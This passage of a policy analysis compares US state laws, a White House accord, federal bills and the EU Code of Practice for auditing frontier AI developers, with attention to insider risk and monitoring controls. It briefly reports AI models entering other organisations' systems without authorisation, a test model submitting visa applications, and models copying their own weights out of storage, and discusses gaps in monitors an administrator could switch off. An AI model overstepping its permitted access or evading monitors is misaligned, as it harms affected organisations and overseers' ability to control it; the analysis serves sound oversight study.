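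Only California's attorney general can enforce these duties, by suing the developer for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish or send a required document, report an incident, or follow the company's own framework, as well as making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The penalty applies only to large developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, whereas the EU can fine a company 3% of its revenue.

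### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. She had objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

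The amendment brought the law close to California's, with the same thresholds and four kinds of incident. This weakened it on insider risk. The version Hochul first signed counted theft of weights, failed controls and unauthorised use as reportable incidents, according to the National Law Review. That version also let the attorney general read a company's unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final law gives the attorney general no equivalent right.

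New York sets a shorter deadline than California. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. It therefore can't wait until its own investigation is over to report.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) places a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The office has these powers:

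- It receives and reviews incident reports, and can pass them to other government bodies, including the attorney general.
- It receives the summaries on internal use, and a company needs its agreement to depart from the quarterly schedule.
- It collects a disclosure statement from each large developer at least every two years. The statement must name everyone who owns 5% or more of a privately held developer.
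- It charges the large developers for the cost of running the scheme.
- It can make rules, including rules that require companies to report or publish more.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file one or to correct false information in it. For other violations, the attorney general has to sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

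### Can the New York office examine a developer?

The office can receive information, but it can't examine developers the way regulators examine banks. The statute gives officials no right to enter a developer's premises, interview an engineer, inspect access logs or test a model. A developer must name a person to receive the office's inquiries, but the law doesn't specify how fully that person must answer.

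The department uses its powers under other laws to send examiners into banks. The RAISE Act is part of the state's general business law and doesn't extend those powers to AI developers.

Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad, which is a fair description of the rulemaking. The office could, for example, require developers to report each quarter how many people can copy unreleased weights, or to explain fully what caused an incident. A rule that let officials question OpenAI's engineers would be much harder to defend in court, because the statute refers to additional "reporting or publication requirements".

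State Senator Andrew Gounardes has proposed a bill that would go further by having the office set minimum standards for safety frameworks, according to LegiList's *S 10456*. The office could then object if a framework was too weak, as well as if a company had broken it. The bill has been in committee since May 2026.

The RAISE Act is also limited to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A developer that trained a model in another state and let only staff there use it would not have to tell the New York office about it.

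### Illinois adds an outside auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. It copies most of the text of California's law and uses New York's 72-hour deadline and penalties. Illinois is also the first state to require an annual outside audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

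According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), companies must file disclosure statements and follow the whistleblower rules from 1 January 2027. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. The Act gives no later date for incident reports, so that duty presumably also begins in 2027.

The developer picks the auditor and pays for the audit. State officials don't have to approve the choice. The Act does set some conditions:

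- The auditor must have relevant experience, including experience of working with specialists in the safety of frontier models.
- Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer can't make the fee depend on the result.

These conditions rule out the most obvious conflicts of interest, but they don't clearly exclude an audit firm that earns most of its income from one developer and wants its contract renewed next year.

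The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read material on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. This helps prevent theft, but an auditor without notes will find it harder to prove a finding that the developer disputes.

The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The assessment includes whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority to do their jobs, one of the few questions in these laws that bear directly on leadership. A good auditor should notice, for example, if the head of security can't refuse an order from the chief executive to copy the model weights.

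The state sees less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general. Either office can request access to the report, but the company may still redact it.

The audit covers compliance with the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The duty to report incidents is in another section. An auditor would check how the company says it identifies and responds to incidents, but wouldn't necessarily check that it had reported them all to the state.

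In the terms used earlier for banks, this is an audit against a standard, and the company writes much of that standard in its safety framework. Unlike a British section 166 review, it doesn't let officials set the questions or require the auditor to tell them about suspected breaches.

### One incident in three states

Suppose that in March 2028 an engineer at an AI company copies the weights of an unreleased model and sells them. The company discovers the theft on 10 March and dismisses the engineer. Nobody has been hurt, so none of the three states requires an incident report.

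On 3 April the buyers use the model to disable a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. At noon on 20 April, the company sees convincing evidence that the attackers used its stolen model. Because the theft has resulted in a death, it now counts as a critical safety incident.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report due by | 5 May | Noon on 23 April | Noon on 23 April |
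| Who receives it | Cal OES | The office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| What the state might learn later | Any relevant risk assessment, in a summary on internal use | The same, plus any details that the office requires by rule | The same, plus the redacted report of the next annual audit |
| Highest penalty for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

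The company would report the theft to New York and Illinois 44 days after discovering it, and to California up to eight weeks after. If the buyers seemed likely to attack again, the company would also have to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

A report of a few sentences could satisfy all three laws. The company would have to give the date, describe the theft and the death, and explain why the incident qualified. It wouldn't have to send the access logs or a list of other people who could copy the weights.

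The offices could then pass the report to other agencies. Police could investigate the engineer under ordinary criminal law. If the company had promised in its framework that two people would approve every copy of the weights, but the engineer had needed no approval, the attorney general could sue the company for breaking its promise. Attorneys general can also demand documents under their ordinary investigative powers, which would probably be more useful here than anything in the AI laws.

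None of the three offices could order the company to reduce the number of people with access, as a bank supervisor could.

### What has become public so far

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit incident reports, and developers can also submit their summaries on internal use. The page doesn't show how many submissions have arrived. Large developers should have been sending these summaries since early 2026, but outsiders can't tell whether they have.

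California must publish an annual report on incidents starting 1 January 2027. New York's first report follows in 2028, and Illinois must publish its first by 1 January 2029. The information will be anonymous and aggregated, so if California has received only two or three incident reports, readers may learn little more than the number.

No lawsuit under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026. The companies may have complied, or the attorney general may have had little ability to detect violations.

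### The "trust but verify" argument

California's approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state legislature cites in SB 53. The fullest defence is the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026 by Singer and colleagues. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI changes so quickly that rules written too early may lock in policies that don't work, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm.
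2. A law should therefore produce evidence about the risks, which legislators can use to write better policies later.
3. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so governments should trust them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it.
4. Government bodies can verify what the companies claim about risks and safeguards.

If all four hold, the state gets flexibility and independent accountability at the same time.

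The worry about early rules is well founded, given how quickly models became too capable for the British institute's hacking tests. A developer probably does know more than Cal OES about how its models work, but it may still not be candid, especially about its own leaders.

The premise about verification is the weakest. Under SB 53, Cal OES must review incident reports, but it has no power under the law to demand the records behind them, test a model or send inspectors. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law offers "no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement would instead depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) finds that the law provides no dedicated regulator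 and no binding regulatory authority.

Singer and colleagues acknowledge much of this, writing that California needs better evaluation and assessment and must also make sure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. They cite models that gained unauthorised access to outside databases as evidence that the risks are now real. But SB 53 would require a report of such a break-in only if it met one of the four definitions, and officials can't verify claims about incidents that nobody had to report.

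They also warn that California will have to respond if AI fully automates AI research, because progress could then accelerate sharply. Much of that research would happen inside the companies, and the state relies on confidential summaries to learn what happens there.

Verification also requires qualified people, and government and AI developers compete for them. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, now works at Cal OES and should help the office interpret what developers submit. His co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised the group, has joined OpenAI.

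Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step and want more to follow. Their argument holds up as a case for a first step, because some evidence is better than none and New York and Illinois have already built on the California text. It doesn't justify leaving the law as it is, because California is trusting developers' reports and still lacks most of the means to verify them.

### The case for federal pre-emption

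Congress could pre-empt these laws by passing a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Supporters argue that one national rule would be simpler than a growing number of state rules, because developers offer the same models across the country. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois Act as part of an "emerging patchwork".

Davis Wright Tremaine considers the same three laws substantially harmonised and, in practice, a national standard. State lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so a large developer can hardly avoid them. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours and hires an auditor for Illinois would meet most of what the other two states require. The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is therefore fairly weak for frontier developers at the moment, though it would become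 stronger if more states wrote their own laws.

A better argument for federal law is that the federal government can assess models more competently, because it has classified intelligence, the NSA's experts and CAISI's testers. A state emergency office can't easily judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and it makes little sense for three such offices to try separately.

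Congress had not pre-empted state AI laws by early December 2026. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. Six months after the order, states were increasingly passing AI laws anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft House bill. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The ban would very likely cover all three state laws. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law. The draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley (2026),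 in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft would also require audits of frontier developers twice a year, more often than Illinois requires. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, even though Trahan helped write it, and unions and consumer advocates also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

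By September, Senate negotiators were drafting a tougher bill that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Later that month, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to act on the dangers of AI before the November elections.

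The elections have changed the negotiations but haven't settled them. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects members of the new Congress to want heavy regulation, but notes that any bill must survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the result won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

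All three state laws let companies follow equivalent federal rules on incident reporting instead, once state officials have approved those rules. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal law that also required comparable audits.

Pre-emption would be worth accepting if the federal law included real powers to examine developers, but not if Congress merely copied SB 53, because the lack of verification would then extend nationwide and states could no longer correct it. If a three-year freeze began before a federal office was ready to receive developers' summaries on internal use, developers could stop sending them to the states in the meantime.

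### Scope, access, findings and consequences

Companies decide most of what to write about the subjects the legislatures chose. New York's office can add subjects by rule. No state office has express power under these laws to select and examine a particular internal project.

State officials can see only documents, and relatively few of them. The Illinois auditor can see much more, but works under a contract with the developer. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own rules on protecting model weights has a reasonable chance of finding an administrator with too much access, but is much less likely to find a project that the chief executive has kept off the company's records.

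The findings go to emergency agencies, a financial department and attorneys general, and the public receives redacted or anonymous versions. None of the laws requires officials to tell a company's board what they conclude. In Illinois the developer receives the full audit report, but the Act doesn't require anyone to show it to the directors.

The penalties in these laws are small for companies of this size, and they fall on the company rather than its leaders. The definitions also favour leaders. A company must report the incident if an engineer takes the weights without permission and someone dies, but if the chief executive approved the copy, the company could argue that the access was authorised and that it had nothing to report. California and Illinois protect safety staff who disclose serious dangers, and state officials may have no other way to learn of the project.

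## Auditors hired by the companies under the White House accord

Six AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. No law requires them to do so by then, and Illinois won't require outside audits until 2028. The companies agreed the date with the government, but they appear to decide what the auditors will review. The audits are therefore hard to classify as either an attestation, where management picks the claims, or an examination, where a supervisor sets the scope.

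### What the companies signed

President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, and Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use the term. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the executives were the chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the EU's Code of Practice, did not sign the accord.

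The accord is two pages long, and one of them holds the signatures. The fullest account of the text is a report by the news agency ANI, in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company commits itself to have:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
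- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they reveal;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended";
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

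The passage about hacking follows from that summer's incidents. Mascellino notes that by the time of the signing, Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and said they would carry out the measures either way.

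A large bank has much the same arrangement, with controls in each business, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that hears from everyone. It also has OCC examiners, who have no equivalent under the accord.

### The task force and its dates

The administration runs the accord through a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, with Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson as vice chairs. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That period ends in mid-February 2027.

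Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, lead a working group on the accord. Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders then told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

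The language was strong, but the October meeting did not discuss any new laws or regulations, according to a White House account that Stan relays from Bloomberg. It did commission a report from the president's science advisers, which will cover "model control and accountability," cybersecurity and biosecurity.

The accord itself contained no dates. The task force and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, and the White House published them that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out five commitments:

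| Deadline | What each company has promised to have by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | A team of its own that watches over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | A contract with an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | If possible, a first meeting at which independent directors review compliance |

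The promise about the board committee is weaker than the others, because the companies only "will aim" to hold the meeting, according to the White House wording quoted by Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post). Oddly, each company must hire its auditor a month before it has to have the standards that the auditor would presumably use. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet all five of its deadlines before its auditor had tested anything.

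### What the accord leaves open

In the White House's wording, companies "hire" their auditors, so each company chooses its auditor and almost certainly pays it. The auditor must be independent, but the published terms don't define independence. The Illinois law at least rules out the most obvious conflicts of interest. The accord doesn't require anyone in the US government to approve an auditor, whereas in Britain the FCA must do so.

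The standard is just as loose, because the auditor checks whether a control is "operating as intended" and the company decides what is intended. If a developer intends its monitoring software to check one in every thousand of an agent's actions, and the software does so reliably, the auditor can truthfully report that the control works. The accord doesn't clearly require the auditor to judge whether one in a thousand is enough.

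The January standards could help, but the White House describes them as "minimum internal standards for internal controls", and it is unclear whether the six companies will share one set or each write their own. A common set may come eventually, because the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. An auditor could then report that one company's controls fall short of what the other five accept. If each company is instead audited against its own standards, the company with the weakest standards will have the best chance of a clean report.

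The published terms do not cover access. Suppose one of the companies uses a monitor that raises an alert whenever an AI agent tries to reach a system outside its test environment. The auditor samples 200 alerts and finds that staff never looked at 30 of them. This is a useful finding, and the board committee could insist on a remedy. The auditor then asks who has the password to switch the monitor off. The company can reply that the contract covers only the monitor's performance, and the auditor would have no right under the accord to demand an answer.

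The accord names only the board committee as a reader of the auditor's report. Neither the accord, as ANI reported it, nor the December statement requires the company to publish the report or give the government a copy. Michael's reporting system is for incidents, so the task force would have no reason to hear of thirty unread alerts if they never led to one. The signatories expect the audits to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, which will be difficult if neither group can read the results.

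After a bad finding, the committee is supposed to make sure that the company fixes the problem. The accord sets no penalty if the company doesn't, and the committee may find it hard to overrule a chief executive. A company that advertised a clean audit it had never received could face a lawsuit for deceiving its customers, but under ordinary consumer law, which would apply without the accord. The White House could also pressure the company, as it did Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026, if it learned of the finding.

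### An attestation with a government deadline

Under the White House accord, officials negotiate the deadlines by which management has to act, but the company, as far as outsiders can tell, writes the auditor's questions and so controls what anyone can find out. Under section 166 in Britain, the authority writes the questions, although the firm may propose and pay the reviewer.

On the published terms, the accord's audit is closer to an attestation than to an examination. It differs from a pure attestation because the companies have accepted a list of subjects that the auditor's work should cover, and a company that left out cybersecurity would be breaking its word to the president. If the January standards are specific and shared, auditors will check the companies against a standard, though one that the companies wrote themselves.

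The accord could also move towards examination without any change in its text. The task force could ask the companies to put certain questions to their auditors and send it the answers, and the events of June suggest that American developers find such requests hard to refuse. But these requests have no settled limits. The next officials could stop making them, and the current ones might never make them of a company with which they are on good terms.

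For insider risk, the most valuable part of the accord is probably the phrase "during training and deployment". It covers models that the public can't yet use, including those with no release date, which Executive Order 14409 does not cover. An employee who used an unreleased model to break into another company's systems might well set off the controls that the accord requires, though their stated purpose is to catch misbehaving models. The terms don't mention model weights or administrator accounts, so an auditor would check those only if the company included them in the contract.

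The accord is poorly suited to addressing leadership risk. If a chief executive ordered a private version of a model with no safeguards, and it did everything the executive wanted, it would be operating as intended.

### The argument over auditors the companies choose

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg defended the accord at the White House by pointing to the several layers of auditing and controls the companies had accepted, and to the public's need to be confident that the technology works as intended. The wider case for the accord rests on speed, expertise and its use as a basis for later law.

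The companies are due to have auditors three months after signing the accord. Illinois left almost eighteen months between the governor's signature and the start of its audit duty, and the draft House bill of June 2026, which also provides for audits, has not become law. When models improve as quickly as they did in 2026, a check that starts in January is much more useful than the same check in 2028. However, the accord sets a date only for hiring the auditors, which is the quick part of an audit.

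The argument from expertise is also sound up to a point. A developer's own engineers know best where its controls are weak, and CAISI, the obvious federal body for the job, has struggled to keep a director. Private auditors can hire specialists at salaries the government can't match. All of this supports using private auditors, but it doesn't settle who should instruct them.

The best argument for the accord is that it could serve as a basis for law. Auditing a frontier developer is new work, and auditors who have done it for a year will know which records to ask for and which answers to distrust. A legislature could turn their practice into rules, and the signatories have already said that this may make sense. But someone outside the companies has to see what the auditors learned. If every report stays with a board committee, Congress will know little in 2028 beyond the fact that audits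 took place.

Critics object to self-policing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, argues that the companies pioneering AI shouldn't be left to regulate themselves (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*).

On its own, this objection is too broad. Banks also check themselves, and few people would want them to stop. The objection is stronger if the accord replaces public supervision, because a voluntary scheme that seems to be working gives legislators a reason to wait. There is no good evidence yet that the accord has led them to do so.

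### Grading how much an auditor saw

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, offers one way to limit management's control of an audit's scope. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier developers. The paper sorts audits into four "AI Assurance Levels", according to how deeply the auditor looks and how much a reader can rely on the result.

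A level 1 auditor has limited time to examine particular systems and limited access to non-public information. The best current audits are roughly at this level. A level 2 auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's own statements and considers risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4, which they consider out of reach for now, move towards continuous verification.

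In the example of the unread alerts, a level 1 auditor might receive the company's own summary of how staff handled them. A level 2 auditor would probably want to see the original log and talk to the people on duty. That auditor would also have good reason to ask about the password, since it affects the security of the whole company.

Under these levels, management would still choose the auditor, and a company could buy only a level 1 audit. But readers would at least know from the grade how little the auditor had seen. If the task force asked all six companies for level 2, management could no longer shrink the scope below that. The accord already provides for auditors, so this would be a fairly small amendment. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose could deal with firms that sell lenient audits.

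The draft House bill of June 2026 goes further than the accord by letting the government decide who may audit. CAISI would license "independent verification organizations" to audit developers for critical safety incidents, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. If an auditor found a potential hazard, the developer would have to report it or face a civil penalty of $1 million per violation. This duty would close one of the accord's widest gaps, which is that a company can keep a bad finding to itself. Some in the industry have objected to what they call an aggressive auditing regime and to the duty to share data.

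The FRONTIER Act, another federal proposal, would match the depth of review to the size of the company. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, describes three classes:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would owe transparency reports and incident reports.
- A "large" developer, with $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year.
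- A "very large" developer, with $5 billion and $10 billion respectively, would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation for ongoing assessment. The post puts about five companies in this class.

Ongoing assessment suits insider risk better than an annual visit, because administrators change between visits and a company can tidy its list of passwords the week before the auditor arrives. But the developer would still hire the verifier, and verifiers competing for about five very rich clients would have a strong reason to please them.

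### Giving the model to a public board

Two Senate bills would assign the reviews to public officials. Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the earlier one in July 2026. It would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board based at NIST and require developers to register their frontier models. Developers would also have to give the NSA a model's weights and details of how it runs at least 21 days before putting it on the market, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Fines would start at $100,000 for each day a model remains available in violation of the rules. A year of fines would total at least $36.5 million, a noticeable amount that the largest developers could still afford.

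The July bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model by what it can do, not by the computing power used. The definition covers a model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, and also one that "could be modified" to do so. Including modifiable models is useful against insiders, who may be able to remove a model's safeguards. If the NSA had the weights, it could try such modifications itself, but it would also hold copies of the most valuable models in the country, which would make its own insiders a risk.

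In September, Warner and Schatz proposed a different bill, with an AI safety board under the Commerce Department. Developers would have to share any new model with the federal government before releasing it, Grube reports. With Andy Kim, a Democrat from New Jersey, they tried to force a Senate vote on the bill around the time of the accord, but a Republican objection blocked it. Warner has promised to keep pushing for the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

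| Design | Who sets the scope | What the reviewer would see |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company, within the subjects the accord lists | What the contract allows |
| AVERI's level 2 | The level sets a minimum; company and auditor settle the rest | More non-public information, and risks across the company |
| Licensed verifiers in the House draft | The law, with CAISI deciding who may audit | Evidence of critical safety incidents |
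| Warner's July bill | Public officials | The model weights and details of how the model runs |
| Schatz–Warner bill of September | Public officials | The model, before its public release |

Unlike the accord, the Schatz–Warner bill would require a developer to give officials its model, which they could test for whatever worried them. The bill's main advantage over CAISI's agreements is that a developer could no longer refuse. But officials would learn little about the company from having its model. In the example of the alerts, a board with the finished model could find out whether it tends to break out of its test environment. The board would not learn from the model that staff had ignored 30 warnings, or who could switch the monitor off.

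A level 2 auditor is much more likely to find those things and would also be more useful against a dishonest administrator. The auditor's weakness is that management signs the contract. Congress could combine private auditing with public supervision by letting a public board write the auditor's instructions and read the report, much as the FCA does. The board also would not have to wait for a release. Under both Senate bills, a developer must hand over a model only when it plans to put the model on the market, so officials would never see a model that the company kept for itself.

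## Employees and administrators as a risk

The EU's Code of Practice contains the most detailed rules on insider risk that frontier developers have accepted. American state laws cover the subject in one clause, and neither the testing agreements nor the White House accord has a published rule on what staff may access. Even in Europe, companies do most of the checking themselves.

### What the Code requires

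A company that signs the safety and security chapter of the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) must set a "Security Goal", which names the attackers its security should stop. Measure 6.1 requires the goal to include insider threats. The glossary's definition of these covers disgruntled employees, industrial spies who get themselves hired, senior management, and AI models that copy their own weights out of secure storage, as well as accidental leaks.

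Signatories have to plan for outside attackers, whom the glossary describes as comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The glossary has no similar benchmark for insiders, so a company can decide whether to guard against one resentful researcher or several administrators working together.

Measure 6.2 requires security measures that meet the goal, including those in Appendix 4. Under "Insider threats", the appendix lists four:

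- background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights or the systems that control access to them, or who might reasonably gain that access;
- training for staff in how to recognise and report insider threats;
- sandboxes, or sealed-off computing environments, to keep a model from copying itself out;
- checks of the training data for signs of tampering.

Most of the protection against a dishonest engineer comes from other parts of the appendix, which apply to outsiders and insiders alike.

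| What the company must do | How it helps against dishonest staff |
|---|---|
| Keep a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights | The company knows where copies should be |
| Control access to those devices, with alerts if someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage | Security staff may learn of a theft as it happens |
| Encrypt stored weights and decrypt them only for legitimate use | A copied file is harder to use |
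| Admit only necessary staff to data centres and other sensitive workplaces, and inspect them regularly | Fewer people can reach the machines |
| Authorise only the people and software that need access, and check the list at least every six months | People who change jobs lose access they no longer need |
| Limit how many people can reach the weights through less protected interfaces | Fewer people are in a position to steal |
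| Test the integrity of personnel periodically | The company learns whether its precautions against insiders work |
| Run intrusion detection on all networks and devices, with a team that responds to alerts | Unusual activity by staff may stand out |

"Unreleased" weights are presumably those that the public can't download. OpenAI sells access to its models but keeps most of the weights private, so the measures would still apply after a model goes on sale. The Code requires security measures until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

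An inspector could confirm in a day whether the register exists and whether someone has checked the list of authorised people in the last six months. Other measures leave more to the company's judgment. The appendix sets no maximum number of people with access, and it only requires special hardware to protect weights in use "as appropriate".

Appendix 4 also doesn't require a company to have two people approve any copying of the weights or to record what its staff do with a model, though both precautions matter for insider risk. The Code mentions monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, but only as an example of a safety measure, and a company may choose others instead.

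### Substitutes and exemptions

A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. It must justify the substitute in its Model Report, which also describes the security goal and every security measure. This flexibility is sensible because a company that owns its data centres needs different controls from one that rents computing power. But the AI Office has to judge from a written description whether the substitute works as well, and it may not receive the description until the model is on the market.

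Companies may also phase in the protections as a model becomes more capable, so a model in early training can have fewer of them.

The AI Office's text exempts a model from all these security duties if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because nobody gains much by stealing something worse than what is already free. That reasoning is fair for theft but doesn't cover other kinds of misuse. A company may still serve millions of customers with an exempt model, and an administrator could read their conversations or alter the answers they receive.

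The exemption compares single versions of models, but the Code doesn't explain how to rank two models when each outperforms the other at some tasks. The exemption probably doesn't cover the strongest American models, which were still ahead of the open Kimi K3 in hacking in July 2026. It will cover more of the older American models as open models improve.

The evaluator METR's website has a sample of the document that a signatory would write, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which repeats the exemption. Its list of protections includes "limiting unmonitored internal access to model weights", which is slightly better than the Code's wording because it makes monitoring explicit. A signatory could adopt that phrase, but the Code doesn't require it to.

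Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, so it doesn't have to follow the code's Appendix 4. Article 55 of the AI Act still requires it to provide adequate cybersecurity, but the AI Office would first have to establish what "adequate" means for a company with its own methods.

### One clause in three state laws

SB 53 deals with theft by staff in a clause about a large developer's published safety framework, which must describe how the developer approaches securing unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same clause, except that the company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the subject. The Illinois General Assembly copied California's wording, and its version applies from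 1 January 2028.

New York's wording is a little stronger. If a law only requires a company to describe how it "approaches" security, a paragraph of general principles might be enough. Because New York requires the description to be "in detail," the attorney general could argue that such a paragraph doesn't comply.

None of the three laws lists any measures, so a company that promises only "appropriate access controls" risks little. Signatories of the Code already have to check their list of authorised people every six months, but if they promised the same checks in California, missing one would expose them to a lawsuit there as well.

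The clause also covers only the modification and transfer of weights, so it doesn't apply to an administrator who uses a model for a private project. Another clause requires the framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use, but its example is a model that gets around oversight, and it doesn't mention a person who does so.

California's SB 53 defines an incident more broadly in its whistleblower chapter than in its reporting chapter. Under the whistleblower definition, a theft of weights counts if it leads to property damage or loss, even when nobody is hurt. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it doesn't require the company to report anything. Under it, a security engineer who guards the weights should qualify for protection. If the company skipped an access check that its framework promised, the law would protect the engineer for telling the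 attorney general.

### The institutes and the accord

No published agreement between a developer and the British or American institute specifies which employees may use a model or copy its weights. The British institute's tests of companies' internal monitors come closest, but a company can decline them.

The UK government also has a *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which it wants to use as the basis for a global standard. Like the institute's tests, the code is voluntary.

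The published terms of the White House accord don't mention staff access either.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

The best-known case of apparent insider misuse at a frontier developer involved a system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before a user writes anything. Anyone who can edit the system prompt can change the answers every user receives without changing the model's weights.

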